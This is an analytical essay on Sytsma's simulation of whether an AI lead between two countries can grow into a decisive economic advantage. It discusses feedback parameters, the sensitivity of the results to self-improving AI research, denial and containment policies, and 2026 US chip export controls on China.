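The two sides differ in the quality of their AI (x), in how widely their economies use it (z) and in the hardware they have to run it (h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means equality and 0.5 means a lead of 65 percent. The gaps change every year according to three equations:

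dx/dt = φ + λ₁·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λ₂·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λ₃·h

Here y is the income gap, also as a logarithm. The first equation includes min(z, h) because a country learns only from the AI it has enough hardware to run. In the second, better technology leads to wider use, and a shortage of hardware limits that use. In the third, a richer leader buys more hardware.

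| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λ₁ | How fast a technology gap shrinks (if negative) or widens (if positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | How fast a deployment gap shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | How fast a hardware gap shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
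| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much a lead in income adds to the hardware lead | 0.003 to 0.1 |

Sytsma drew each value at random from a range, with every value in the range equally likely. Some ranges are based on data. The range for λ₂ is based on the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent adoption, and the range for λ₃ is based on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. Sytsma concedes that β and ρ have no precedent, so their ranges run from no effect to a dominant effect.

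The most important symbol is λ₁. When it is positive, a lead in AI widens by itself, because better AI does better AI research. When it is negative, the follower copies faster than the leader can exploit its lead. In that case, if deployment produces no learning, the first equation is the one behind the a/d ceiling, with φ as the edge and −λ₁ as diffusion.

Income depends on technology, deployment and capital. If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, y is x + z. Sytsma also simulates slow investment. In that case, a lead in technology and deployment that would eventually double the leader's income raises it by only 62 percent at first. With plentiful hardware, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but cannot stop it.

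### When a lead grows by itself

The head start lasts between three months and two years and then fades. What happens afterwards depends on the feedback between the gaps.

Suppose that hardware is plentiful and λ₁ is negative. A technology gap of x adds ρ·x to the deployment gap each year, and the follower's catching up removes a fraction −λ₂ of it, so the deployment gap settles at ρ·x/(−λ₂). Learning from that deployment then adds β·ρ·x/(−λ₂) to the technology gap each year, while copying removes −λ₁·x. The lead grows if learning adds more than copying removes, which means that

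β·ρ > λ₁·λ₂

Sytsma derives the same condition in an appendix and shows that leads fade only if a second one, λ₁ + λ₂ < 0, also holds. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year on its own, and the product on the right is 0.04. Leads then fade if β and ρ are both 0.1 and grow if both are 0.3.

Sytsma calls this route the development flywheel. Companies that deploy AI widely learn how to improve it, and better AI has more uses. In the simulation, with the ranges in the table, the condition holds for about 86 percent of the draws in which λ₁ is negative. But deployment soon grows beyond what the hardware can support, and from then on hardware limits the pace of growth.

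The hardware route starts at that point. The leader spends part of its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it deploy more AI, learn more and earn more. With fast investment, this loop makes the lead grow if

β·μ > λ₁·(λ₃ + μ)

If λ₁ and λ₃ are both −0.2 and β is 0.5, μ has to exceed 0.057. In Sytsma's scaling, that means investing roughly 6 percent of GDP in AI infrastructure. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was a few tenths of a percent of world output. The top of the range, 10 percent, would be a wartime level of effort.

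The intelligence explosion happens whenever λ₁ is positive, even without either loop. The lead then cannot fade at any permitted values of the other parameters.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma simulated eight combinations of head-start length and investment speed. The leader reached 100 times the follower's income in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the combination. Starting from equal incomes, it would have to gain about 26 percent on the follower every year to get that far ahead within 20 years. Lowering the threshold to 50 times adds only about one percentage point to the share of runs that reach it.

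Leads faded in about 21 percent of all runs. In the remaining 28 percent, the lead met the mathematical condition for growth but stayed below 100-fold. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. A decisive economic advantage in the technical sense can therefore stay small for a long time.

A longer head start made little difference to whether a lead grew, but it affected how large the lead became. With fast investment, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of 100-fold outcomes from 46 to 62 percent.

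Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive λ₁. The other 82 reached it by accumulation alone, 80 through hardware and two through the flywheel. In a shorter essay also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years.

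The 96 percent refers to runs with a positive λ₁, but another loop may have contributed more in some of them. Sytsma counts a run as an intelligence explosion even if λ₁ is barely above zero and reinvestment in hardware contributed most.

### How much one range decides

The range for λ₁ runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so five draws in eight are positive. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs therefore have a built-in assumption that a technology lead widens by itself, and their results can show only how quickly. About 78 percent of those runs reached 100-fold, compared with about 5 percent of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λ₁.

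The headline share is a weighted average of these two figures, and the weights come from the range. Someone who keeps everything else in the simulation but holds a different view of λ₁ gets a very different answer:

| Probability that λ₁ is positive | Share of runs that reach 100-fold |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 5 percent |
| 10 percent | 13 percent |
| 25 percent | 24 percent |
| 50 percent | 42 percent |
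| 62.5 percent (the simulation) | 51 percent |
| 100 percent | 78 percent |

Sytsma states that the model is not a forecast and that its ranges are deliberately wide. But the shorter essay concludes from the 40 to 60 percent figure that decisive outcomes do not require exceptional assumptions. The simulation cannot support that conclusion, because it is disputed whether a positive λ₁ is itself an exceptional assumption.

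The upper limit of 0.50 is based on the current rate of AI software improvement, which is a factor of about four a year, or 1.4 in natural logarithms. Sytsma assumes that automated research would make progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI in the wider sense, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader rather than spreading. Multiplying 1.4 by three (the increase in speed from one to four), by a half and by a quarter gives 0.53.

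That number is the speed at which the gap would widen, whereas λ₁ is a rate that the model multiplies by the gap. The two agree only when the leader is already 2.7 times ahead. With a λ₁ of 0.50, a 100-fold lead grows at a rate of tenfold a year, while a half-percent lead grows by only a quarter of a percentage point a year. Correcting the mix-up would still leave the follower far behind, since a steady gain of 0.53 a year would also produce a 100-fold gap in technology in less than nine years. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes only the leader automates AI research, when a follower three or four months behind might automate its own after the same delay.

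The model also puts no upper limit on the lead. If a leader starts 65 percent ahead and λ₁ is 0.50, the first term alone gives a ratio with nearly 4,800 digits after 20 years. Sytsma notes that the gap would become very large but stay finite if followers caught up faster as it grew. The feedback might also end. Suppose that λ₁ is 0.25 for five years, then falls to −0.15 because AI research gets harder. A 65 percent technology lead would grow to 5.7-fold in the first five years, then shrink to about 1.5-fold over the next ten.

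The negative half of the range has the opposite bias. Its average is −0.15, so followers close about 15 percent of the technology gap each year, much more than the roughly 2 percent that economists find for whole economies. AI models spread unusually fast, so a high rate is reasonable for the models themselves. But if the skills needed to use them spread at only 2 percent a year, the hardware route in the earlier example would need a μ of 0.008 instead of 0.057.

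The sign of λ₁ is hard to tell from current data. Open-weight models have stayed three or four months behind while AI progress has sped up, so the gap in ability has probably widened. A small positive λ₁ would widen the gap, but so would a constant delay while progress accelerates, even if the lead itself had no effect on progress.

### Starting from half a percent

The simulated leaders begin with an advantage far larger than half a percent. With a head start of 0.5, the average value, the leader is 65 percent ahead after one year, a lead that would take a century to build at half a percent a year. At that average value, even the shortest head start, three months, puts the leader about 13 percent ahead, and the leader gets such an advantage in technology, deployment and hardware at the same time. The largest head start, a value of 1 for two years, gives a sevenfold lead.

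Still, the equations can be run with a smaller initial lead. If a leader begins with technology 0.5 percent better and only the λ₁ term operates, its technology will be ten times as good after 61 years if λ₁ is 0.1, after 25 years if it is 0.25, and after 12 years if it is 0.5. Any λ₁ above about 0.06 produces a tenfold lead within a century. Under this kind of feedback, even a one-off lead of half a percent could grow into dominance, which it never does under ordinary compounding.

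But feedback that turns a half-percent lead into a tenfold one would also amplify chance events. If the follower made a discovery worth 1 percent in the first year, it would take the lead and the feedback would work in its favour. The model has no random events, so the side that starts ahead always stays ahead. Nobody can measure the quality of a country's AI to within half a percent, so neither side would know which one the feedback was helping until the gap was much larger.

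### Early and late counter-measures

Sytsma then tested two policies a follower could use against a growing lead. For each run that reached 100-fold, he went back to when the leader's income was five times the follower's and applied one of the policies for the rest of the 20 years. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses measures such as technical standards and procurement rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets, so that the leader deploys and learns less.

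| Policy from a fivefold gap onwards | 100-fold outcomes avoided, λ₁ positive | 100-fold outcomes avoided, accumulation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0 percent | 30.1 percent |
| Denial, medium | 6.2 percent | 67.5 percent |
| Denial, strong | 11.5 percent | 92.8 percent |
| Containment, weak | 0.3 percent | 9.6 percent |
| Containment, medium | 0.6 percent | 14.5 percent |
| Containment, strong | 0.8 percent | 19.3 percent |

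Strong denial works in more than 90 percent of the accumulation cases but only about 12 percent of the others, where it mostly gives the follower about one more year. Sytsma explains that hardware and deployment come after an intelligence explosion in the causal chain, so restricting them does not remove its cause.

Strong denial's 12 percent success rate also reflects how little it changes the cause, since it lowers λ₁ by only 0.06. Positive values of λ₁ run up to 0.50, so this turns about 12 percent of that range negative. Medium denial turns 8 percent negative and weak denial 4 percent, which are also close to their success rates. Containment does not change λ₁ and almost never works. The match between these shares and the success rates is partly luck, because a negative λ₁ does not guarantee that a lead fades, and some runs count as avoided only because they reach 100-fold after year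 20. A policy that lowered λ₁ by 0.3 would look much more effective, but the simulation offers no evidence on whether such a policy exists.

Acting earlier helps. If the follower starts strong denial while the gap is still small, it avoids about 25 percent of the 100-fold outcomes with a positive λ₁. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force, but the accumulation cases do not bear this out. There, strong denial works almost as well at a fivefold gap as it does earlier, and moving from weak to strong denial at that gap triples the success rate. (These figures rest on only about 80 runs.)

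A follower may also be unable to carry out such a policy. To deny the leader advanced chips, the follower must control chips that the leader cannot make for itself, and the leader is more likely than the follower to have that control.

### Labour, allies and war

The model assumes that AI can do all human work equally well, so people never hold up production. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a lead in deployment then raises effective labour less than proportionally. If AI supplies a quarter of a country's effective labour, deploying 10 percent more AI raises the total by about 2.5 percent. This weakens the loops that run through deployment and income and could tip a lead from growing slowly to fading slowly, but it does not affect a positive λ₁.

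Sytsma expects the weakening to disappear as AI takes over more of the work. That is right if AI and people can replace each other fairly easily. If some human work is indispensable, additional AI eventually adds almost nothing, and a lead in deployment, however large, stops producing a lead in income.

The model has no allies, third countries or trade between the two sides, and neither side can fight. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage is not the same as the power to coerce. Nuclear weapons protect North Korea from a country whose economy is more than 500 times as large as its own, and the simulation's benchmark is only 100 times.

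Leaving out war also removes one of the follower's main options. On the way to a 100-fold gap, the leader gains an average of 26 percent a year on its rival, well above the 16 percent that made preventive war worthwhile in the bargaining example. A follower that expected this would have a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader in the first few years, long before the gap reached fivefold.

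### Chip controls and the hardware route

In November 2026 the United States, which leads in AI, tightened its restrictions on the hardware available to China, the main follower. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres abroad. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau said its new rule would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions this way (BIS, 2026).

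According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small cluster by the standards of companies that train leading models. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American buyers are exempt.

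In Sytsma's equations, such controls raise ψ, the push that widens the hardware gap, and bring λ₃ closer to zero because the follower catches up more slowly. If they halved the rate at which China closes the hardware gap, from 20 to 10 percent a year, the μ needed for a self-sustaining lead in the earlier example would fall from 0.057 to 0.029. The controls could therefore start a feedback loop that the leader's spending alone would not.

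Hardware already seems to limit what Chinese developers can do. The Business Times reports, again from anonymous sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. If every new Kimi model arrived 64 days behind the best closed models, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did on Raschka's measure, and the lag then grew each day until the next release, Moonshot's average lag would rise from about five months to about eight. It would rise further if less computing power also made each new model worse. Other Chinese companies release models in between, so China's lag would grow by less than Moonshot's.

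The model leaves out a direct effect of hardware on technology that worries Moonshot, which needs chips to train its models. In Sytsma's equations, hardware improves technology only by allowing more deployment, from which the leader learns. Sytsma calls direct effects important but sets them to zero to keep the model simple. Including them would strengthen the hardware route, so the count of 82 runs in 4,000 may be too low.

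A hardware shortage can also hold back deployment, as the τ term assumes. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new users after releasing Kimi K3 because it did not have enough computing power, according to *没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？* (roughly, "Can large models run without Nvidia?", 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu.

The same article suggests that the follower can close part of the gap. Z.AI runs its models on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips, and the delivery company Meituan has trained a large model entirely on Chinese hardware. These chips are less efficient. In the later stages of training very large models, Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches 30 to 35 percent of its theoretical speed, compared with 40 to 50 percent for Nvidia's H100. Reuters found that Chinese developers also train on the output of American models, a practice called distillation, partly to make up for the chips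 they cannot buy. In the simulation, distillation makes λ₁ more negative and works against the hardware route. American companies' defences against distillation raise λ₁, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers facing both these defences and limits on the chips they can buy.

US policy on chip exports has been unsteady. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on selling certain chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The hardware route takes a median of about 14.5 years in the simulation, and controls that change every few months may not widen the gap for that long. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September that restrictions on chips, chip-making machines, smuggling, remote access and distillation could together widen the American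 lead considerably over three to five years.

Rhodium Group's December 2026 research note, *Recursive Self-Denial*, treats self-improving AI as central to the American debate over these controls. The value of the delay that the controls cause again depends on λ₁. If λ₁ is positive, a lead that the controls widen by a few months keeps growing after they end. If it is negative, China starts to close the gap as soon as it has enough chips of its own, unless American hardware spending has by then grown large enough to sustain the lead.
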